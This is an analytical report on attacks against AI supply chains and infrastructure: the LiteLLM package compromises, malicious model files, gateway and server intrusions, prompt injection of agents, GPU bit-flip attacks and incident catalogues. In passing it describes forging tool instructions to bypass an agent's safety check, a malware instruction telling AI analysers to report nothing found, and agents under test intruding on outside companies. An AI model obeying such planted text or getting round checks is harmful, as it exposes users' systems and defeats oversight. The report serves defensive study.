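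The attacker next tried to make the official release process take its code from a malicious repository. This change needed approval, which the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Publishing normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the team had temporarily allowed any two engineers to approve a release instead, to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway, though more conspicuously.

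On 21 October, at about 11:40 UTC, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The maintainers had introduced signatures after March so that users could check where a release came from. Those signatures would have exposed a file uploaded with a stolen password, but this attacker had acted before the signing, as with training data poisoned at its source. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. This leaves attackers one less thing to steal, but would not by itself stop an attacker who controls the release process.

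The October release also reached users of LiteLLM's official container images, which are ready-made bundles of the gateway and everything it needs. These images had escaped the March attack because their packages were pinned to fixed versions. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October several of the images' standard labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected versions. The malware again ran every time Python started. It collected much the same credentials as in March, along with passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

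PyPI blocked the release after 1 hour and 44 minutes. The infected images remained available for 2 hours and 40 minutes because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by this release, and the attacker was still unidentified.

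### Model files that run code when loaded

A model file should only need to contain the model's parameters, which are numbers, and a description of how they fit together. Many older files also contain instructions. Python's built-in format for saving objects, *pickle*, stores the steps for rebuilding them, and a step can call any function that Python can find. An attacker can add a step that runs a command on the computer that loads the file. The model may still load and work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

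Safer file formats leave out the instructions. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, developed a format called *safetensors* that holds the name, size and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A correct loading program has nothing to execute. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, instead restricts how pickle files are loaded. Since early 2025, it has by default refused to call functions outside an approved list when loading them.

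Both approaches rely on the loading software. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a specially made file could run code in older versions, even in restricted mode. A flaw in Hugging Face's loading software became public in June 2026. Some models come with their own Python code because the standard library does not support their design. If the user agrees to run that code, storing the parameters in a safe format does not protect against it.

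Scanners check files for suspicious function calls without running them. They catch crude attacks but can miss a file designed to evade them. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged them just after the malicious step. The scanner stopped at the damage, but Python executes the steps in a file in order, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the damaged part.

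ReversingLabs thought the two files were probably a test of the method. A year earlier, another security company, JFrog, had found about a hundred models on the site with malicious code, and some may also have been researchers' experiments. Anyone with a free account can upload such a file, so the uploads show only that people are trying the method. Neither company identified a victim. Download counts would not establish harm either, because scanners and automated copying services also download models. The evidence of harm is therefore considerably stronger for packages, because of Mercor's confirmation, than for model files.

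### Security problems without an official number

Companies often check their software against public lists in which each known vulnerability has an official number. The malicious Trivy release received one, and the March versions of LiteLLM have an entry in PyPI's advisory list. But most security problems that developers of AI projects discuss have no such number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) collected 312,868 security discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, and fewer than 0.1% had one.

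A discussion may be a question, a duplicate or a complaint about a setting, none of which should receive a number, so we can't conclude that more than 99.9% of vulnerabilities go unrecorded. But a company that relies on numbered vulnerabilities to decide what to fix will miss problems that developers have already described in public. An attacker can read the same discussions and may find a usable weakness at very little cost.

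### What the package attacks cost

Neither LiteLLM attack required knowledge of machine learning. The attackers had to understand GitHub, Python packages and cloud accounts, and they could have used the same skills to attack software unrelated to AI, such as an accounting program. In *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, the OECD's monitor classes the March compromise as an AI incident, although the malware did not alter any model.

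In October, the attacker spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems before publishing, but it is not publicly known how many hours the attack took in total or how the attacker found the key. The key had been usable for 136 days by then, and cancelling it in May would have closed this route.

Each success also made TeamPCP's next attack easier. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware in one package steals developers' publishing tokens, which the attackers then use to put malware in the next package. One misconfiguration at Trivy let them compromise LiteLLM and, within three days, Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Boost Security thought the group had stolen more access than it had time to exploit. The attackers partly automated sorting through the stolen credentials by using a free scanning tool to test which ones still worked. They began exploring victims' cloud accounts within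 24 hours of confirming that a credential was valid, according to research by Wiz that Hartman summarises.

Defenders caught all three malicious releases within hours. The Telnyx package lasted longest, at 3 hours and 42 minutes. The quick response did little for anyone who had already installed the malware, because copying keys takes moments. PyPI recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. With that setting, ordinary updates would not have installed any of these releases. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises users to let those through separately. If everyone waited, accidental discoveries like McMahon's would come later too, although security companies also scan new packages without installing them for actual use.

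Supply-chain attacks also carry risks for the attacker. Thousands of organisations have reason to investigate, and Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP. The attacker also has little control over whom the malware reaches. Someone who wanted to tamper with one hospital's liver model would need that hospital to install a particular package in the few hours before it is removed. A hospital that pins its software to fixed versions might not install a new version for months.

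## Attacks on gateways, model servers and workflow tools

Attacking a running server is more direct than poisoning a package and waiting for the right victim to install it. Many AI systems include *serving components*, which are programs that run a model or pass requests to it. Companies often leave these programs and the tools around them open to connections from the internet. A single flaw or a missing password can then let a stranger read the server's secrets or run code on it.

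### What each kind of server holds

An AI gateway such as LiteLLM stores an organization's provider keys and gives each application a *virtual key* instead. A virtual key works only at that gateway and can have a spending limit. Administrators manage the gateway with a *master key*. An intruder may find all three kinds of key in the gateway's database or settings, and may also be able to read the questions and answers that pass through. According to *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, one database record often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit.

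A *model server* loads a model into memory and answers requests with it. It holds the model file and often runs on expensive graphics processors. Ollama, a free program for running openly available models, asks for no password by default. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a stranger who can reach an unprotected Ollama server can delete its models, fill its disk with other models, or create new ones with a system prompt of the stranger's choosing. (A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to a language model.)

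An *experiment tracker* such as MLflow records the settings and results of each training run and often stores the finished models. It needs access to the company's data and model storage, so the machine it runs on often has credentials for the company's cloud account.

A *workflow tool* such as n8n or Kestra runs a series of tasks, for example reading an incoming email, asking a model to summarise it and posting the summary in a chat channel. It stores a login for each service it connects to. Because the tool is designed to run tasks, an intruder who can create a workflow may also be able to run commands on the server without exploiting another flaw.

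### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra server and a server running RAGFlow, which finds relevant passages in a company's documents for a language model to use in its answers. In each case, Microsoft judged with high confidence that the attacker had probably exploited software reachable from the internet, but it was less sure about some of the specific flaws.

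The evidence from the LiteLLM gateway was consistent with an attacker combining two published flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and the other can let an outsider skip the login. The attacker's code read the gateway's environment variables and sent out the provider keys, the master key and the database connection details. It had three ways of sending them, in case the network blocked one. The attacker then installed a program disguised as an ordinary system service. They also looked for other criminals' cryptocurrency miners, deleted those miners' scheduled tasks, and prepared the server to mine. Next, they used the stolen connection details to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys. To keep access, they added their own login key to a service account and locked some files against changes.

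The attack on RAGFlow was slower. The attacker first got the server to fetch a web address the attacker was watching, which showed that an outsider could make it send requests, and ran code on the server several days later. Microsoft lists several published flaws that could have allowed this, but does not attribute the intrusion to any of them. The attacker's code found the part of RAGFlow that saves settings for model providers and added a step that sent each new key to the attacker. It also changed RAGFlow's start-up files so that the added step loaded every time. The step hid its errors, so the settings page kept working even if the theft failed. A company that replaced its keys there without finding the added code would have sent the new keys to the attacker too.

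Microsoft names one flaw in Kestra. It lets a stranger bypass the login and create a workflow that runs commands. The attacker used one to collect cloud keys and database passwords from the environment variables of other programs on the same machine, then downloaded a widely used miner from its public release page, renamed it and started it. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer separate files for an investigator to find.

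Microsoft concludes that the attackers sought credentials, lasting access and money from mining in all three cases, though the details varied a little. The attackers went after credentials each time, but they did not install a miner on the RAGFlow server. They created a way back into the LiteLLM and RAGFlow servers, while the nearest equivalent at Kestra was a miner that kept running after the attacker's session ended. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another mining case, found by the security company Darktrace in July, in which the gateway led to Amazon's service for running models.

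Microsoft sells security software, and its evidence comes largely from machines that run that software. A company with no monitoring would not appear in the evidence, and three cases can't show how common these intrusions are.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

In April 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed that the gateway copied the caller's key into a database query without separating it from the query's instructions, so a caller could send a false key that contained a database command. The gateway ran the query before deciding whether the key was valid, so the attack needed no login. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after GitHub listed it in its global database.

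That interval is counted from the wider listing. The maintainers had published the flaw on their own project page almost four days earlier, so the first attempt Sysdig saw came more than five days after the earliest public notice. But Sysdig sees only part of the internet, and somebody may have attacked another gateway sooner.

The attacker had evidently prepared, because they went straight for the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and settings. When one table's name failed in lower case, they tried it with the correct capitals. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, so the episode is evidence only of an attempted theft. *Expert Insights' Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* reports that attackers responded even faster to a different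 LiteLLM flaw, making hundreds of attempts on the day the patch came out.

Attackers moved just as fast against MLflow in August 2026. A flaw let strangers make the tracking server send a web request and show them the response. In the cloud, each rented machine can collect its own temporary credentials from an internal address, which the MLflow server can reach but outsiders cannot. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the official record of the flaw, shows that MLflow checked the address a caller supplied but not the redirects it followed from there.

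The security company watchTowr found attackers stealing cloud credentials and other secrets this way, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. It said the first attacks came within hours of the flaw receiving its official number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks. The listing is good evidence that the attacks were real, but neither it nor watchTowr's warning includes a victim count.

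Thieves also test stolen credentials quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that held fake Amazon keys. Over six days, six rented machines took 53 of the keys and tried each one on the cheapest model in Amazon's Bedrock service within ten seconds of stealing it.

Owners are much slower to respond. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the median exposed n8n server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version. Of the servers whose version it could read, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw (Hinton 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Some of these servers may not be exploitable, because some flaws need particular settings and an owner may have blocked the attack in another way. Even so, attackers who start within two days of a disclosure will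 find plenty of servers that nobody has updated.

### What decoy servers record

Security companies run decoy servers (honeypots) that imitate real ones and record what strangers do to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents.

Many of the attackers knew the software well. On LiteLLM, they read the master key from the running program's memory because no file contained it. They also asked the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, run up charges on the owner's account or move on. On another decoy, an attacker hid a miner where an administrator might overlook it, in a folder named like the settings folder of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

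On several agent tools, attackers apparently used prompt injection to make an agent run a command that contacted a server they controlled. Once that contact confirmed that the agent had obeyed, they sent further commands and, in the successful sessions, installed a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the wording of the prompts and reconstructed it from the commands that followed, so prompt injection is an inference. If it is correct, attackers have used prompts written by hand to gain control of the machine running the agent.

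Wiz gives no totals, so its account shows what attackers do but not how often. Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine. But large counts can come from very few attackers. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 requests that tried to make a gateway send a stored key to an outside server. All of them carried the same browser identifier, and each address typically sent exactly 159 requests on a single day. At that rate, seventeen addresses would account for all but one of the requests. Zenity concludes that a single automated tool was responsible.

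Decoys also miss selective attackers. Someone who wants to change one hospital's liver model has no reason to attack a server unconnected to that hospital, and an experienced intruder may recognise a decoy and leave.

Planting decoy data on real services can expose intrusions that the owners have missed. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials to companies that run models for others, and watched for anyone using those links or credentials. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders were copying requests inside three of these companies. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them.

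In the largest breach, the intruder took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The company had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the intruder was evidently copying traffic as it arrived. Customers' real requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too. The method detects only thieves who use what they steal, so it may have missed other breaches.

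### What exposure counts leave out

Internet scans count the servers that strangers can reach. In September 2026, Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, addresses at which AI software answers requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before letting a request through, as Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. Censys had counted 267,915 servers in July, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. Much of the difference between the two companies' counts probably comes from what each counted as AI software. The Censys count includes 113,926 servers running n8n, a workflow tool that began as general automation software, so some of them may not use AI.

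Neither company's total counts only servers that an attacker could take over. Some products have their own login page, which a check for an HTTP gate might miss, so more than 2% of the endpoints may have had some protection. An open server may also hold nothing of value. In a 2025 Cisco scan described by Tailscale, only about 20% of some 1,100 exposed Ollama servers hosted models. Intruder, another security company, scanned about a million services and found many that looked freshly installed and had no authentication. It scanned only addresses that began with "ai" or "llm", so it missed servers with less obvious names.

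Scans can count other companies' decoys as real servers. They also miss servers behind a firewall, which an intruder may reach from elsewhere in the network. The companies that publish these figures sell security products, so they benefit if the problem looks large.

Testing whether a gateway accepts a known password gives stronger evidence that an attacker can get in than finding that its address is open. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways (9.6%) accepted the example master key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). An attacker can get into those gateways without exploiting a software flaw.

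### What an intruder on the host could change

Someone who controls the host can also change how the AI system behaves, often without altering the model. The simplest target is a threshold. If an intruder changed both limits in the Pennsylvania liver rule (40 units, and 10 below the spleen) to 20, a patient whose liver measures 30 and spleen 49 would no longer count as having a fatty liver. This would affect every later patient with similar readings, whereas altering a scan affects only one patient.

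An intruder can edit a language model's system prompt, for example to make a bank's assistant give customers a fraudster's phone number. This takes a sentence of ordinary English and no retraining. Customers rarely see the full text that reaches the model, so they would struggle to notice the change. Dragos found one seller of model access that quietly adds about 1,000 tokens to every prompt.

An intruder can also replace the model's answer without changing the prompt. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how researchers started with an ordinary user's account on a gateway, exploited several flaws to become an administrator and then ran code on the server. In their demonstration, a developer's copy of Claude Code sent its requests through that gateway. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers used LiteLLM's extension feature to replace the model's answer with a forged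 instruction to use a tool. They also rewrote the information that a safety check relied on, so the action appeared to have approval. The attack did not depend on an error in the model's output, so a more robust model would have been just as easy to bypass.

Changing the model's weights (its learned parameters) takes more preparation. An intruder who can write to the model file can replace it, for example with a backdoored version, but must first obtain or train the replacement and make sure it works with the rest of the software. The server also has to load the new file, which may require a restart. Checking the file's hash at start-up would reveal the swap, unless the intruder can also alter the check.

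### Corrupting weights through memory faults

*Rowhammer* is a way to change data in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip a bit. An attacker whose program shares the memory may therefore be able to alter another program's data.

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. This memory responds slowly and renews its charges often, so an attacker has less chance to disturb them. The researchers worked out how the card arranges its memory and used its parallel processing to read rows fast enough to flip bits. On an A6000, a card for workstations and servers, flipping one bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

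A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the number's scale. A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and flipping the most significant of those five bits turns it into 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times too large. As the error passes through the network, it can overwhelm the contributions of all the other weights. Flipping one of the number's least significant bits would hardly change the weight.

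The attack requires running a program on the same physical card as the victim and getting an important weight into a memory cell that flips. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, blocks the attack in this form, though switching it on slows the card somewhat and reduces its usable memory. An accuracy of 0.1% with 1,000 possible classes is no better than guessing, so a hospital would probably notice the damage within a few scans. The method makes more sense for an attacker who rents time on a shared card and has no other access to the victim's model, since somebody who already controls the host could do the same damage by deleting the model file.

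### Whether intruders have altered a model's behaviour

Microsoft's account of the three intrusions does not mention any altered outputs, prompts or weights, and neither do Sysdig's, Wiz's and SecurityWeek's accounts of the LiteLLM and MLflow attacks. The RAGFlow intruder came closest to such tampering by changing the code of the application around the model, but used the change only to copy keys.

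There is evidence that some people who run AI services tamper with models' answers themselves. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study from April 2026, examined routers, which resell access to many models through one address and can read everything that passes through. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* attributes the study to researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and several partners. They tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. According to ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security*, nine of the 428 inserted harmful commands and 17 accessed decoy Amazon credentials. The effect on the customer is much the same as if an intruder had taken over the company's own gateway, but the operators did not have to break in because customers had chosen to send them their traffic.

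The lack of reports of intruders altering AI systems' results is weaker evidence than it may appear that this rarely happens. Security companies mostly look for stolen keys, cryptocurrency miners and unexpected programs, so they might not detect a changed threshold or an extra sentence in a system prompt. Decoy servers are also unlikely to attract this kind of tampering, because they have no patients or customers whose results would be worth changing.

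## What incident records show about the routes attackers use

Several organisations collect reports of attacks on AI systems from many sources, so their records are broader than any one security company's investigations. But they accept different kinds of reports, and some mix criminal attacks with researchers' demonstrations.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems have failed or caused harm. Journalists, users and researchers submit reports, and reviewers check them. In August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports, Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for "evasion", which returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning", which returned six. Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that data poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples would feature in 30% of attacks by 2022.

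The search is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because it depends on the words used in the reports. Many of the reports are news stories, and a journalist covering a fraud is unlikely to call it adversarial machine learning. For example, the database now has an entry on ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for deceiving face recognition. Neither search term would match the phrase "deepfake-based account fraud" in the entry's title. The term "evasion" could also match irrelevant stories, such as those about tax evasion.

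The database has grown since. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, counted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. The earlier figure of 1,600 is higher because it counted reports, and several reports can describe the same incident.

### MITRE's case studies

The ATLAS catalogue is more useful here because each of its case studies sets out the steps of one attack. MITRE also labels each case as an "incident" or, if researchers or testers carried it out, an "exercise". The catalogue held 68 case studies in July 2026, compared with 33 in September 2025 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE also adds older cases, such as an August 2025 demonstration against Google's Gemini that it added in July 2026, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks doubled over that period.

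Of the 52 newest case studies, 39 are exercises and 13 are incidents. The incidents used these routes:

| Route | Incidents | What the attackers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made evasion | 4: wigs at an identity check, altered phishing pages, the ProKYC tool, malware containing a planted instruction | A verdict of "genuine" or "safe" |
| Malicious packages, extensions and model files | 3: models on Hugging Face, Amazon's coding assistant, an email tool for AI agents | Control of machines, deleted files, copies of emails |
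| Stolen credentials | 2: resale of access to language models, a group making forbidden images | Use of models at someone else's expense |
| Exposed servers | 1: clusters running Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many machines | Computing power and keys |
| Mass querying | 1: three Chinese AI companies and Anthropic's Claude | A model with similar abilities |
| AI service as a tool against other targets | 2: malware that took orders through OpenAI's service, malware that had a language model write its commands | Espionage and stolen files |

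Six of the 13 are system-level attacks and four are hand-made evasions. None of MITRE's summaries describes an evasion perturbation.

Some of these recorded incidents may not have been attacks on real victims. MITRE's entry on ProKYC explains how a buyer could use the tool, but names no victim. The malware with the planted instruction was an unfinished prototype that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. The instruction, which told any AI analysing the file to report that it had found no malware, failed on every model that the security company Check Point tried. The two malicious models on Hugging Face may also have been only a test.

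Researchers planted instructions for a language model to follow in 26 of the 39 exercises, but only two of the 13 incidents involved anything similar. This difference may be partly due to who contributes entries. MITRE developed its entries on AI agents with Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents, and two of the exercises are Zenity's own demonstrations.

Researchers also carried out seven of the ten oldest case studies. In two of those seven, they computed inputs against a copy of the target model and then used them on the real one, a translation service in one case and a spam filter in the other. Two of the remaining three were plainly hostile: the tax-invoice fraud in China and the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

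The last of the ten is harder to classify. Somebody took a sample of a common type of ransomware, used a free tool to make many "mutant" versions of it, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Several antivirus companies then began to label the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. MITRE describes this as poisoning the companies' training data. The person's identity and motive are not in MITRE's list of steps, so this may have been an attack, an experiment or a prank.

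An early version of the list, *Case Studies Page*, called its entries "real world attacks on production ML systems" and included attacks by researchers and by red teams, who test a system by attacking it. So "real world" described the target, not necessarily the attacker. MITRE has since made the distinction clearer with its two labels and a grade for the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

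### Six reasons to doubt a "real-world" case

Raff and colleagues applied a stricter definition in 2023. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academia, against an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. They examined eight published cases, mostly from MITRE's list, and found six kinds of reason to doubt that such cases show a real threat:

- The attacker would have had to pass up an easier way to the same goal. This applied to a printed patch, worn on a hat, that interferes with face recognition.
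- The attack would not give a real attacker what they want. Raff and colleagues thought this of the hat, the copied translation model, the spam filter and a sound that makes a voice-recognition system accept an impostor.
- The defender could largely prevent the attack without machine learning, as with the tax-invoice fraud and the voice attack.
- The attack took place only in an academic setting, with selected data and no complete system around the model. The hat, the translation model and the voice attack all fell into this group.
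- Academics attacked a realistic or working system without malice, and it is unclear who would do so in earnest. This was another objection to the translation case.
- An outsider reported the weakness to the company, which then acted on it, so criminals may never have used it. This covered the spam filter, the Cylance antivirus product and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company whose private code was open to anyone who registered an account.

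The eighth case, Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, raised none of these doubts, and it involved no machine learning on either side.

Some of the objections are persuasive. The researchers who copied the translation model covered only one pair of languages, but such services handle over a hundred languages, and Raff and colleagues estimate that a thief would have to repeat the work more than 5,000 times. The large, visible sticker on the hat might attract the attention its wearer hopes to avoid.

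But two of the six reasons do not really cast doubt on the threat. The tax-invoice fraud succeeded even though other means could have prevented it. And when an outsider reports a weakness, Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker would have had the ability and motive to use it. A newer exercise in MITRE's catalogue is an example of this second case. Researchers showed in 2025 that one email, even unopened, could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

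Raff and colleagues left out attacks like the one on Tay, so their eight cases cannot show how often attackers work by hand. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that by 2023 the best-known computed attacks came from researchers, not criminals.

### AI tools in the US catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists software flaws that attackers have actually used. It includes at least six flaws in four AI tools:

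| Tool | What it does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds applications and agents around language models | One in 2025, one in August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | AI gateway | Two in 2026 |
| MLflow | Experiment tracker | One in August 2026 |
| Kestra | Workflow tool | One in September 2026 |

The newer Langflow flaw lets an attacker inject code and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, 2026). Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* covers the older Langflow entry. One of the LiteLLM flaws lets an attacker run commands (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*). CISA added another LiteLLM flaw on 2 September 2026 in a batch of seven that also included the Kestra flaw and one in Starlette, a general-purpose web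 library that many AI servers use (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

These entries are strong evidence that attackers exploit the software around models. The catalogue already had 1,414 entries at one point in 2025, and these six would have been about 0.4% of that total. AI tools are still a minor target by this measure, though most of their entries date from the past few months.

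The catalogue contains almost no information about evasion, because each entry is a numbered flaw in a particular product. A phishing page with a blurred logo does not exploit a flaw of that kind, however often it works. Weaknesses that allow evasion do occasionally receive an official number, as did the spam-filter weakness that Raff and colleagues examined. But a catalogue like this one would not normally record an attack in which a criminal got past a classifier with an unusual picture.

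### Incidents, research papers and disclosure policies

Piao and colleagues compared incidents with what researchers study and what companies ask outsiders to report. They selected the 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved any of 47 AI companies, examined 359 AI security and safety papers from four leading security conferences (2020–2024), and read the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies.

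Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) accounted for over half of the papers, but adversarial examples and model theft made up less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, safety failures and limitations of AI systems for 25%, and misinformation for 15%.

Most of the incidents were not attacks, so the two percentages have different denominators and do not show that researchers study attacks that hardly ever happen. The study reports that 29% of incidents involved either security weaknesses and attacks or a lack of capability and robustness. Because that figure combines deliberate attacks with products that simply worked badly, it cannot show what share of the attacks used a particular route. A comparison limited to deliberate attacks would be much more informative.

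The disclosure policies help explain why some attacks never become public. Piao and colleagues found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection came up 14 times and was eligible for a report in ten of those cases, while adversarial examples came up five times and were eligible in four. A researcher who gets an altered image past a commercial classifier may therefore have no obvious place to report it. Companies that don't mention such attacks might still accept a report under their general rules. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed prompt-injection flaws even though its policy does not mention them.

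### Attacks that leave no record

Intrusions tend to leave evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar address, a new program on the server or a large bill for computing. A successful evasion leaves only a normal result, such as a phishing page that the detector passed as safe. The detector may well have logged that decision, but nobody has a reason to look at it again. The phishing pages in MITRE's catalogue were discovered because the detector's result was uncertain or because another part of the detector caught them.

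An evasion attack may be noticed because of the amount of money stolen. MITRE describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for the selfie that the identity-checking company ID.me required. He received at least $3.4 million before ID.me and the state noticed and reported him. Someone who used the same trick once, for a few hundred dollars, would be far less likely to appear in a catalogue of incidents.

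Companies also choose what to disclose. Piao and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database favours newsworthy events, and that companies may fix technical weaknesses quietly. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024) describes a MITRE scheme in which trusted members exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents, so some recorded attacks are not in the public collections. Public reports often come from companies with particular interests. Security companies, much of whose business is finding malware and intruders, reported seven of MITRE's 13 newer incidents.

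The databases also define AI incidents differently. The OECD's monitor included the March compromise of LiteLLM because the package is part of the AI ecosystem, but MITRE's catalogue had no case study of it four months later. MITRE does include the two pieces of malware that used a language model against ordinary computers, although neither attacked an AI system. In 2026, AI agents under test also intruded on outside companies, and whether those incidents belong in the same count depends on whether the AI must be the victim.

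Different recording rates can reverse the apparent order of two routes. If each kind of attack has a steady chance of entering the records, then

actual attacks ≈ recorded attacks ÷ share of attacks that are recorded

Suppose a collection holds 8 evasions and 92 intrusions, and that 1% of evasions and 30% of intrusions get recorded. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real rates. There would have been 8 ÷ 0.01 = 800 evasions and 92 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 307 intrusions, so evasions would make up 8% of the records but 72% of the attacks. With the same records, the two would be equally common if intrusions were 11.5 times as likely as evasions to be recorded (92 ÷ 8), which doesn't seem far-fetched.

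The formula doesn't help when no attacks are recorded, as with evasion perturbations among MITRE's newer incidents, because it then gives an estimate of zero at any recording rate. It is more useful to calculate how many attacks could have gone unrecorded. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of being recorded, the probability that 298 attacks all went unrecorded would be 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. At that rate, an empty record would be compatible with a couple of hundred attacks, but hardly with tens of thousands.

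The share of intrusions that gets recorded is also uncertain. Attackers exploited exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months before the security company Oligo discovered the attacks. Ray does not require a login, and its developers dispute that this is a flaw because they intended the software only for protected networks. Oligo warned that because of this dispute, some scanning tools do not report the problem, so an owner who checks for known flaws could miss it.

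### Attackers who wanted something else

Even complete records would not show which route is easier, because the attackers had different goals. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk on recent malicious attacks, Liaghati (2025) gave examples aimed at the systems that host AI rather than at the model. That fits the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue and the intrusions Microsoft investigated. But most recorded intruders wanted keys or computing power, which an adversarial example cannot provide. The criminals who resold access to language models needed working credentials, and Sysdig estimated that their use of a single model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. These intruders' choice of route shows nothing about how someone would try to make a scan-reading model miss a tumour.

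The useful cases are those in which the attacker wanted a wrong answer, and MITRE's catalogue has five clear ones: the tax-invoice fraud, the wigs, the phishing pages, ProKYC and the malware with the planted instruction. All five attacks went through the model's input, and none needed a break-in or a computed perturbation. The tax-invoice and wig frauds brought in millions. The phishing pages used altered logos that got past the logo-detection model, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

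The case of the wigs also shows that an attacker may not need to fool the model. The selfie and the licence photograph showed the same man, so the face comparison could be correct. The error was accepting a forged licence. Even a face-recognition model that perfectly resisted adversarial examples would have made the same match.

In two other cases, the corruption of Tay and the uploads to VirusTotal, people without access to a private server changed what a system learned. Tay's users did it partly by telling the chatbot to repeat what they said. In all seven cases, people apparently used inputs that the system already accepted from outsiders, such as a photograph, a web page, a file or a message.

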